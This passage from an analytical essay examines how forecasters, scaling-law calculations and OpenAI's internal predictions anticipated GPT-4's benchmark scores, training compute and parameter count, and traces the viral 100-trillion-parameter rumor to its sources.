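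Expertise alone doesn't make forecasts accurate. In 2021, Steinhardt expected lower scores on MATH than the Hypermind crowd did, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even lower ones. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, describes a mid-2022 survey in which AI researchers predicted when AI would reach milestones such as writing an essay for a high-school history class. They expected some of these to take years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months, according to the blog. Steinhardt suspected that effort explained much of the difference between the experts who forecast well, who had written out numbers with a little money at stake, and those who forecast badly in hallway conversations.

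Planned Obsolescence cites all this as evidence that language models surprised nearly everyone in 2022 and 2023. Its best evidence on test scores is from June 2022 and concerns Chinchilla and Minerva. The evidence that GPT-4 itself was a surprise comes more from the survey and from researchers' later comments.

The participant who commented on Steinhardt's post had entered both the Hypermind contest and the tournament, but skipped the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did. Another reader replied that prediction markets are supposed to encourage insider trading. The participant disagreed strongly, arguing that anyone who learns something under a confidentiality agreement has no right to bet on it, though the traders at the Manifold party apparently thought otherwise.

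His absence can't explain Hypermind's low median, because one forecaster hardly moves a crowd's median and GPT-4 only finished training in the month when the Hypermind forecasts closed. Still, forecasts from late 2022 reflect what people without inside knowledge believed, plus any information from insiders who were less scrupulous than he was.

Crowds had underestimated AI test scores before. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) analyzed 69 questions from a separate set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Metaculus users had underestimated test scores but overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers, so they weren't simply pessimistic about AI. Later forecasters seem to have come closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that a survey's median forecasts were almost exactly right on a set of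 very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved), but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

### Which forecasts GPT-4 beat

The table gives the July 2022 forecasts for the best scores in June 2023. GPT-4 achieved the best MMLU score, and the version that Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned achieved the best MATH score.

| Forecast | Test | Median | Result | Signed surprise | Percentile of the outcome |
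|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | MMLU | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 | far above its range |
| Steinhardt | MMLU | 82% | 86.4% | +4.4 | 66 |
| Metaculus | MMLU | 82% or slightly higher | 86.4% | +4.4 or slightly less | close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind | MATH | 64.1% | 69.6% | +5.5 | within its range |
| Steinhardt | MATH | 73% | 69.6% | −3.4 | 41 |
| Metaculus | MATH | 74% | 69.6% | −4.4 | below 50 |

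GPT-4 clearly beat Hypermind's forecast for MMLU, and its MATH score was far above what Hypermind's crowd had expected in 2021. It roughly matched the forecasts of Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd, scoring a few points above their medians on MMLU and a few below on MATH. Steinhardt judged both forecasts well calibrated, though he admitted that two results are too few to establish this. The results still show that some careful people expected a model about as good as GPT-4 eight months before OpenAI announced it.

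## Predictions calculated from scaling laws, outside and inside OpenAI

Two forecasts of GPT-4's performance came almost entirely from formulas, while Steinhardt and the crowds on Hypermind and Metaculus combined numbers with judgment. In February 2023 McAleese, an outsider, calculated that GPT-4 would score 78.9% on MMLU, which was 7.5 points too low. By then OpenAI had used small models to predict GPT-4's results on two measures that it chose itself, and it reported that its predictions were very close.

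McAleese had to guess how much compute OpenAI had used, and his guess was about a quarter of the later estimate. The low guess could explain his entire forecasting error, although the arithmetic behind this explanation is less reliable than it first appears.

### Loss and scaling laws

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 1.87 to 15.4%. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because a writer's next word can't always be predicted with certainty.

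A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict the loss of a larger one. McAleese took his from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who had trained more than 400 models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss of an ideal model with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the second term by 54%, and multiplying the text by ten cuts the third by 48%.

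For GPT-3, the second term is 0.061 and the third is 0.251, for a total loss of 2.002. By this formula, having too little text added much more to GPT-3's loss than having too few parameters. OpenAI had followed an earlier scaling law, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, under which extra compute should go mostly toward more parameters. Hoffmann's group found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. They trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and far less training text. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher than Gopher on MMLU.

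It took several years to explain why the two laws disagreed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers traced the difference to details such as how to count parameters and how carefully to tune each model, which matter most in the small models used to fit scaling laws.

### McAleese's calculation, step by step

In *GPT-4 Predictions*, McAleese first estimated training compute from the hardware. He assumed that OpenAI had used 2,000 to 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one to six months, with each chip delivering 160 trillion operations per second, about half of its theoretical peak. A short simulation over these ranges gave a median of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with an interquartile range from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴. The median is 18 times GPT-3's training compute and corresponds to roughly 5,500 chips running for ten weeks.

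McAleese then divided the compute between parameters and text. Altman had told a meetup that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, and DeepMind's tables of ideal model sizes suggested 175 to 280 billion parameters for this compute budget. He chose 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, that combination needs 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than his budget.

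The scaling law then gave the loss:

L = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.122 = 1.873

All of the predicted improvement over GPT-3 comes from the third term, because he kept the number of parameters the same and increased the training text thirteenfold.

To estimate how a model with a loss of 1.873 would score on a test, McAleese used the same formula to calculate the losses of five earlier models, then fitted a straight line relating those losses to the models' MMLU scores. The last column below, calculated from his figures, gives the MMLU score on that line at each model's loss.

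| Model | Calculated loss | MMLU score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 | 1.873 | 86.4% (published later) | 78.9% |

The line is so steep that a difference of only 0.01 in loss changes the predicted score by two points. It also fits two of the five models badly, because GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same calculated loss but scores 16 points apart. By the standard formula for a fitted line, the prediction for GPT-4 has a standard error of about 8 points, even if the loss is exactly right. McAleese published a single number without a range, so the outcome can't be given a percentile, but a miss of 7.5 points is about the size of error to expect from this line.

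### An 8% miss or a 50% miss

McAleese graded his own predictions in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*. He gave his MMLU prediction as 79.4%, half a point higher than in the original post. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the prediction was 7.0 points too low, or 8.1% of the actual score. He called the prediction "fairly accurate".

McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong, but it got 13.6% wrong, so he had predicted about 50% more errors than it made. A reader disagreed with him, arguing that errors are a better measure when scores approach 100%. McAleese replied that a student with 91% and a student with 99% both get an A. A reply to this compared flights that are 99% safe with flights that are 99.99999% safe, which are nearly the same in percentage terms, though the first kind would mean dozens of crashes an hour.

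Both calculations are correct, but one divides the seven-point error by GPT-4's share of right answers and the other by its share of wrong ones. It is more useful to compare McAleese's forecast with one that required no calculation. A forecast that GPT-4 would equal the existing record of 75.2% would have been off by 13% on McAleese's measure, which makes his 8.1% look less impressive. He expected GPT-4 to beat the record by about four points, and it did so by eleven. The Steinhardt and Metaculus median forecasts of about 82%, made seven months before his post, were closer.

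His other predictions had mixed results. He expected GPT-4 to handle 8,192 tokens at once, which was right for one version, but the other handled four times as many. He also expected a text-only model, as Altman had said it would be, but GPT-4 accepted images.

### How much compute OpenAI used

The usual figure for GPT-4's training compute is Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Epoch AI labels "low-precision". It calculates such figures from the training hardware and the length of the run, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and a utilization rate. That rate is typically 30% to 50% in large runs because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

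McAleese underestimated the number of chips more than the training time. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) says GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. If OpenAI used A100s, it would have needed between 16,000 and 27,000 of them to reach the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. McAleese's median run was only a few weeks too short, but it had about a third as many chips as even the lower of these figures. Readers had warned him in the comments on his February post that OpenAI's 10,000-chip cluster of 2020 had since grown, and that Morgan Stanley was reporting 25,000 chips for the next model.

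Epoch AI's compute figure is 3.7 times McAleese's median and at about the 95th percentile of his distribution. For this kind of guess, he was far off on compute and only moderately off on the test score.

Metaculus users had forecast the same quantity in *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022), which opened in January 2022. Their final median was 1.3 × 10²⁵, and the question resolved at 2.1 × 10²⁵, the same number as Epoch AI's estimate. The interquartile range was 4.9 × 10²⁴ to 2.9 × 10²⁵, so the result fell between the 50th and 75th percentiles.

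Like the final release-date median, this forecast is a poor guide to what people expected before GPT-4's release, even though it looks good. The question stayed open until 23 October 2023, seven months after the release, and by then anyone could look up published estimates.

A second Metaculus question, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (Matthew_Barnett, 2022), may be a better guide. It opened in November 2022, and about two dozen people forecast the same number in different units. Their median was about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with an interquartile range from 2.0 × 10²⁴ to 9.1 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's estimate is more than twice the top of that range. This question also stayed open long after the release, but a median so far below the published estimates suggests that most forecasters answered early and never updated their forecasts. If so, McAleese's guess was normal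 for that winter. Metaculus eventually ruled the question ambiguous, although it had accepted an estimate as the answer to the first one.

### The same calculation with more compute

McAleese's method can be rerun with the later compute estimate. What follows is illustrative arithmetic, since nobody made this forecast at the time. In the table he compiled from DeepMind's paper, a budget of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP goes with 280 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. The loss is then

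L = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.092 = 1.834

and the line gives an MMLU score of 87%, within a point of GPT-4's actual score. About two points of the increase come from spending the quarter of the budget that he had left unused, and six from the larger budget.

The assumed split between parameters and text isn't evidence about GPT-4's real design, and the leaked parameter counts are much higher than the one assumed here. Changing the split also has surprisingly little effect on the predicted score, which is 86% with 400 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens, a combination that takes about the same compute.

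The constants in the formula matter far more. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind had rounded its constants too far. Rounding the exponent on the amount of text from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the third term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The fitting software had also stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers at DeepMind confirmed.

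*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that DeepMind's practical advice to increase parameters and text together holds up well despite the faulty fit. McAleese, however, needed the actual loss values. The table repeats his whole calculation, including the line through the five older models, with each set of constants.

| Constants | MMLU with McAleese's 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens | MMLU with 280 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens |
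|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, rounded as published | 79% | 87% |
| DeepMind's, unrounded | 77% | 85% |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 73% | 79% |

With the best-fitting constants, the corrected forecast is 79%, and the near-perfect match disappears. The forecasts are just as sensitive to which models are used to fit the line. With the published constants but without GPT-J, the weakest of the five models, the original forecast rises from 79% to 83% and the corrected one from 87% to 93%.

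In every row of the table, the extra compute adds six to eight points, which is about the size of McAleese's error. His underestimate of the compute therefore probably explains much of that error. But we can't conclude from the rerun that it explains all of it, because the starting point varies between rows by as much as the extra compute adds.

McAleese put more weight on another cause. His method assumed that OpenAI had made no important improvements to its algorithms, and he thought this could explain why his prediction was too low. His example was image input, which seems unlikely to help much on a text-only test. Better training methods are a more plausible explanation. A reader of his February post had mentioned that Google could halve the compute needed to train PaLM by changing what the model was trained to predict. An improvement like that has the same effect on the result as more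 compute, so outsiders can't separate the two without details that OpenAI has kept secret.

### From loss to test scores

Since 2025 several research groups have tested the second half of McAleese's method, in which he converted loss into a score, with mostly discouraging results.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or got worse. MMLU scores rose as loss fell in both experimental setups the paper compared, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise were very different, so a trend fitted to one group's models may not predict the scores of another's.

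McAleese's line was based on models from four organizations, each with its own training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that training data is the main influence on how loss on one text relates to loss on another. This may partly explain why GPT-3 and Gopher had such different scores despite nearly equal calculated losses. McAleese had also calculated the losses from a formula fitted to DeepMind's models, so the figures for GPT-3, GPT-J and PaLM were estimates rather than measurements.

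Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple measured a further weakness of the two-step method in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the scores of the largest. Predicting scores directly from compute gave an average error of 1.5 percentage points. Predicting loss from compute, then using a straight line to predict scores from loss, much as McAleese did, gave an average error of 4.4 points. The two-step method often fitted the smaller models better but predicted the larger ones worse, because the second step magnified errors from the first.

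McAleese couldn't easily have predicted scores directly from compute, because his five models, unlike the Apple models, didn't share one recipe and one mixture of data. Chinchilla used less than twice GPT-3's compute but scored almost 24 points higher on MMLU, which DeepMind attributed mostly to a better balance of parameters and text. A line from compute to score would have missed that difference, while loss captured at least some of it.

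Loss has become a poorer guide to performance as developers have added more training after the initial phase. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this with their ranking on six hard tests. The correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Measuring how closely each model's predictions followed expert solutions to the problems raised the correlation to 0.81. This method helps people choose between existing models, but it would not have helped McAleese, who had no access to GPT-4.

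### What OpenAI predicted

OpenAI did not have to guess its own compute or rely on other companies' models. It trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted a simpler scaling law to them:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The largest of these models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, that is less than a hundredth of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run. It measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and reported that the formula had predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

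McAleese tried to compare this result with his own predicted loss, but he converted OpenAI's 1.2 bits per word to 1.73 nats instead of the correct 0.83. The comparison would have been invalid even with the right conversion, because OpenAI's figure was for computer code and his was for general text.

OpenAI also predicted something closer to a practical ability, the pass rate on HumanEval's short programming tasks. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI took its logarithm, averaged this over a group of tasks and fitted

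−average of log(pass rate) = αC^−k

where α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. The models behind this prediction used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before it started.

OpenAI included only tasks that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and very low rates are hard to measure. It set aside the 15 hardest tasks and sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult the smaller models had found them. Its published chart covers the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's result was very close to the prediction. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, and that the main exception was the easiest group, where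 GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

Hindsight Neglect is a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Scores had fallen as models grew, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI presented this as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict and did not claim to have foreseen it.

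### How far to trust a company's own forecasts

OpenAI made these predictions, measured the results and decided which to publish. It did not say how many other predictions it had made. It registered the two published predictions internally, so outsiders can't check the dates, and it gave no numerical error for either. The charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't repeat the fit in real units. Leaving out the hardest tasks also makes the results look more general than they are, because performance on those tasks is the hardest to predict from small models.

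Some of these problems are less serious than they might seem. OpenAI disclosed the exclusions and the miss on the easiest group, which a company interested only in looking good could have left out. It also had a practical reason to want accurate predictions of loss. A run as large as GPT-4's was too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI had to choose the settings from small models and trust that they would carry over. The loss prediction is the more convincing of the two, both for this reason and because it was a single number from a standard type of formula.

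The HumanEval result is harder to generalize. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used a formula modeled on OpenAI's to predict how Pythia, a family of public models, would perform on grade-school mathematics problems. The predictions became reliable only when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, whereas OpenAI reported success with a thousandth. Their task was harder than OpenAI's because they used models saved partway through training and picked problems at random, while OpenAI had kept only problems that small models could sometimes solve. OpenAI's result is believable for the problems it kept, but it is weak evidence that other skills could be predicted the same way.

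OpenAI's control over its experiments probably also helped. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law among small models when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each size. They found an accurate one only when they tried 256. OpenAI wrote that much of the GPT-4 project went into making training behave predictably at different sizes, which an outsider with a table of published models can't do.

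Researchers outside OpenAI later predicted some of GPT-4's results accurately. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used a formula fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. But the formula needed GPT-4's scores on standard tests as input, so nobody outside OpenAI could have made this prediction before the release.

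## The number of parameters: rumor, forecasts and leaks

McAleese assumed in his calculation that GPT-4 would have 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. That winter, millions of people saw pictures on social media that gave the number as 100 trillion. OpenAI has never published the figure. According to the most widely accepted leak, it is about 1.8 trillion, roughly ten times McAleese's number and one fifty-sixth of the viral one.

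If the leak is right, Metaculus forecasters came closer than either. Their final median forecast, in July 2021, the month before the rumor began, was 3.6 trillion parameters.

### A number from neuroscience

One hundred trillion is a common estimate of the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, in a human brain. In a short 2020 talk, *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*, the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman estimated the cost of training a hypothetical model with that many parameters, which he called "GPT-4HB". GPT-3 would have cost about $4.6 million to train at cloud prices. GPT-4HB, with 571 times as many parameters, would therefore cost $2.6 billion if cost rose in proportion to size. Fridman expected better training methods to reduce this to $325 million by 2024 and about $5 million by 2032.

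Fridman later came to believe that the viral pictures began with his talk, though he hadn't been predicting OpenAI's next product. He told Altman this in a March 2023 interview, published in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He said journalists had taken a snapshot of his presentation out of context and that he should have written "GPT-N" instead of GPT-4. Altman knew the picture as "the big purple circle" but didn't know it came from Fridman.

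The claim that OpenAI planned a model of this size came from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of Cerebras Systems, a startup that makes the world's largest computer chip. In August 2021 Will Knight of Wired quoted him in *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, an article about a cluster of Cerebras chips: "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." Feldman added that it wouldn't be ready for several years.

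Feldman was selling hardware for very large models. Cerebras said its cluster could run a model with 120 trillion parameters, when the largest existing models had about one trillion, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet built a model that needed it. In its own marketing, Cerebras also called the machine "brain-scale" because 120 trillion parameters exceeded the brain's 100 trillion synapses, according to Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2*. Perhaps someone at OpenAI had talked about a brain-sized model as a distant goal, and Feldman attached the name GPT-4 to it. This is a guess, but "several years" fits a distant goal better than it fits a model that came out nineteen months later.

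The same article quoted Altman, who had invested in Cerebras. Asked whether a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would necessarily be smarter, he said it was hard to be sure but he was "optimistic". Such a model would have 17.5 trillion parameters, about a sixth of Feldman's number.

### The denial and the article

Altman denied the figure within weeks, at an online meetup for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. He took questions there on 5 September 2021, the date announced in *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup* (JoshuaFox, 2021). About 250 people came. Nobody recorded the session, and the user who posted notes on the forum LessWrong took them down at Altman's request, so only a secondhand summary survives, in The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future*. Some attendees complained that the notes left out his hedges and the context of his answers.

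According to this summary, Altman said that a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and that OpenAI wasn't aiming for that size with GPT-4. He said GPT-4 probably wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. It would improve mainly through better data, better algorithms and more careful fine-tuning. He also expected many people to be surprised by how much more powerful AI could become without growing in size.

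The article that made the rumor famous came out six days later. Alberto Romero, who writes about AI, had read Wired and published "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters — 500x the Size of GPT-3" on the website Towards Data Science. A blog's repost, *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* (2022), dates the original to 11 September 2021. Romero later took responsibility for the rumor in an apologetic essay, *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, and recalled that Altman's denial came soon after his article. The denial actually came first, unless an earlier version of the article existed. Altman had asked his audience not to share what he said, so Romero may well not have heard about the denial before he published.

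Romero also points out that he strengthened the claim when he retold it. The headline dropped "about" from Feldman's "about" 100 trillion, and he changed Feldman's "several years" to "a few years".

In April 2022 Romero published a correction, apparently the article *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here's What We Know About It*. By his count, about 200,000 people viewed it, twice as many as had viewed the original. He later added a notice to the original marking it as outdated, and denied the number again in a third article in November. The rumor continued despite this. The blog reposted the original on 1 November 2022, half a year after the correction, with the old headline and without the notice.

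Some people kept an open mind even after seeing the correction. In *Rumor*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, daveshapautomator shared the 100 trillion figure as exciting news "if true". Other users soon replied that Altman had said otherwise. A later poster quoted Altman's remarks at some length, then wondered whether "the Cerebras dude was spilling some secret beans".

### The pictures of circles

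ChatGPT's success gave the rumor a much larger audience. In the weeks after its launch, people posted pictures of GPT-3 as a small circle and GPT-4 as an enormous one. Two of these posts got 5 million views on Twitter between them, according to Romero, and he saw similar ones on LinkedIn and Reddit. One post, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, said GPT-4 would "make ChatGPT look like a toy". Romero noticed that the posters rarely gave a source or expressed doubt. He had assumed people would trace the claim back to his article and find the notice there, but few seem to have done so.

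At an event held by the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC in January 2023, an interviewer asked Altman whether a picture of this kind was accurate. He called it "complete bullshit". On 20 January Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the picture. Tech Monitor reported that Altman would not say how large the model was, only that it would not live up to the hype.

Altman's best-known remark from that interview, that people were "begging to be disappointed", was a prediction about what GPT-4 could do. In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he goes on to explain that OpenAI didn't have "an actual AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities) and that people more or less expected one. The remark is often taken to be about the parameter count, and Tech Monitor presented it that way. Expectations about size and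 ability were connected, since a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses sounds like a model that can think like a person.

Altman also said he didn't know where the rumors came from. He'd had a good chance to learn the source of this one, because his comments had appeared in the same Wired article as Feldman's.

### What a 100-trillion-parameter model would have needed

The rumored size was implausible on grounds of cost alone. Hoffmann's group at DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, which became a rule of thumb for using compute efficiently. At that ratio, 100 trillion parameters call for 2 quadrillion tokens of text, and the usual formula gives

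training compute ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ × (2 × 10¹⁵) = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

This is about 57,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The chips that trained GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days would have needed around 15,000 years to do this much computation.

A developer could save compute by using less text. With GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, a 100-trillion-parameter model would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only about nine times the estimate for GPT-4. Fridman's $2.6 billion implicitly assumed this, because he scaled up the parameters and left the text alone. But most of the money would have been wasted. In the scaling law that McAleese used, the loss of such a model is

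L = 1.69 + 0.007 + 0.251 = 1.948

while Chinchilla's is 1.937. By this formula, a model 1,400 times the size of Chinchilla would have been slightly worse at predicting text, because Chinchilla had seen more than four times as much of it. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near this size and its constants are imperfect, so the comparison is only rough. DeepMind also didn't publish it until 2022, too late for Feldman or for Romero's first article. It was available to everyone who shared the circles that winter.

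Using a 100-trillion-parameter model would have been nearly as impractical as training it. At two bytes per parameter, one copy would take up 200 terabytes, the combined memory of 2,500 of Nvidia's larger A100 chips. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that even on the better chips of late 2024, a model of this size would cost about $3,000 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for GPT-4. He thought $3,000 was getting close to the price of hiring a person for the same task.

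In *Will a dense machine learning model ...* (2023), a question that opened on 25 January 2023, Metaculus asked whether any developer would train a dense model of 100 trillion parameters or more by the end of 2025. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. At one point, with almost three years to go, the forecast was 28%.

### What the forecasters expected

Careful forecasts of GPT-4's size began two months after GPT-3 appeared. Metaculus' *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)* (2020) opened on 21 July 2020 and closed on 8 July 2021, with 110 forecasters. Their median forecast was 3.6 trillion parameters, about 20 times the size of GPT-3. This was cautious by the standards of the time, since another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have meant about 20 trillion.

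The interquartile range ran from 1.4 to 8.9 trillion. The median was about two and a half times the lower end, and the upper end was about two and a half times the median. This suggests that the forecasters were thinking in multiples, which is appropriate for a quantity that could plausibly be anywhere from hundreds of billions to tens of trillions. They gave a 2.3% chance that GPT-4 would be smaller than GPT-3 and a 2.4% chance that it would have more than 50 trillion parameters. They therefore considered 100 trillion possible but very unlikely.

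Altman's remarks at the meetup sharply lowered informed estimates. McAleese relied partly on them when he chose 175 billion, and people who followed the field closely often took it as settled that GPT-4 would be about the same size as GPT-3. Retellings distorted Altman's remarks too, in the opposite direction from Feldman's. In 2023, a commenter on *GPT-4 Specs*, a LessWrong discussion, found a Chinese news site that had turned "not much larger" into an announcement that GPT-4 would have fewer parameters than GPT-3.

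*If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* (RyanBeck, 2022) opened on Metaculus on 29 December 2022 and stayed open for two years. It would be very useful to know what forecasters expected in the last weeks before the release, when they had both the rumor and the denial to consider, but the page gives only the final forecast. The median from 70 forecasters was 1.77 trillion, with an interquartile range of 1.68 to 1.85 trillion. That range is within about 5% of the median, and nobody could have been that sure before the release. By the end the forecasters were repeating leaks, and their median is within half a percent of the most popular one.

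Polymarket, a real-money betting market, offers no better evidence. A question about GPT-4's size opened there roughly a month before the release. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) noted that the question had run into trouble because OpenAI had released the model without giving the number. It is probably the same question that Orrery's *The market moved* lists as "Will GPT-4 have 500b+ parameters?", with a price of 50 cents and no trading volume. Since nobody had traded at that price, it isn't evidence of what anyone believed.

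### Three leaks and a slide

Ten days after the release, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. The article was about the power struggle between the two founders and drew on conversations with eight people who knew the inside story. It gave the figure in a single sentence without a source, and OpenAI declined to comment on the article. The reporter may have heard the number from one of the eight, but readers can't tell whether that person had worked on the model.

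Commenters on *GPT-4 Specs* tried to check the trillion-parameter figure by calculation, and two got much lower numbers. One assumed that a copy of GPT-4 ran on a single machine with eight A100 chips, whose 640 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 343 billion parameters at two bytes each. The other used Epoch AI's compute estimate to get about 400 billion, with a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion. The 20-token rule gives a similar figure. If a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, its training compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and setting this equal to 2.1 × 10²⁵ gives N ≈ 418 billion.

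Both calculations were sensible, but a leak on 20 June 2023 suggested why they might have been too low. George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving startup Comma.ai, said on a podcast that GPT-4 was a combination of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion altogether. Soumith Chintala of Meta, a co-founder of the widely used AI software PyTorch, backed this up the same day, according to Romero's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. Neither worked at OpenAI, and they may have heard the same story. In Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, the podcast's hosts asked listeners not to obsess over the GPT-4 discussion because it was "mostly rumor".

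The most detailed account came in July from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, and people usually trace the rounder figure of 1.8 trillion to it. SemiAnalysis based its argument partly on speed. To produce each token, the chips have to read from memory every parameter the model uses. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so a trillion parameters would mean reading about 2 terabytes per token, too much for even eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips to generate 33 tokens per second. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older A100s, for 6 cents per thousand tokens. According to SemiAnalysis, this was possible because GPT-4 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

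That argument shows that GPT-4 can't be dense if it has more than a trillion parameters. But a dense model of under 300 billion parameters would also have been fast enough, so the claim that GPT-4 is that large still depended on SemiAnalysis's sources.

In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide that referred to a model as "GPT-MoE-1.8T". Nvidia supplied the chips for GPT-4 and was in a better position to know its size than a podcast guest. But the label didn't mention GPT-4, and Nvidia could have used a figure that was already common in the industry.

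The case for 1.8 trillion parameters is that several well-placed people gave nearly the same number, though it is unclear how independent they were. Researchers such as Erdil treat it as the working figure. OpenAI has not confirmed it, and Metaculus ruled both of its questions ambiguous. The older question's page gives no reason for the ruling, and the newer question was ruled ambiguous on 17 January 2025.

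### Total and active parameters

The "MoE" on Nvidia's slide stands for mixture of experts, the design that Hotz and SemiAnalysis had described. The Decoder (2023) notes that the idea is nearly thirty years old and that Google had already used it in Switch Transformer, a large language model.

A mixture of experts replaces some parts of a dense network with several parallel versions, called experts. A small gating network selects which experts process each token, and the other experts do no work on that token. Training adjusts the gating network and the experts together. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because these are sections of one network, not eight chatbots with different specialties. The gating network usually makes a new selection at each of the many layers that contain experts.

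Such a model has two parameter counts. The total count determines how much memory the model takes up, and the active count, which includes only the parameters used for a given token, determines how much arithmetic training and use require.

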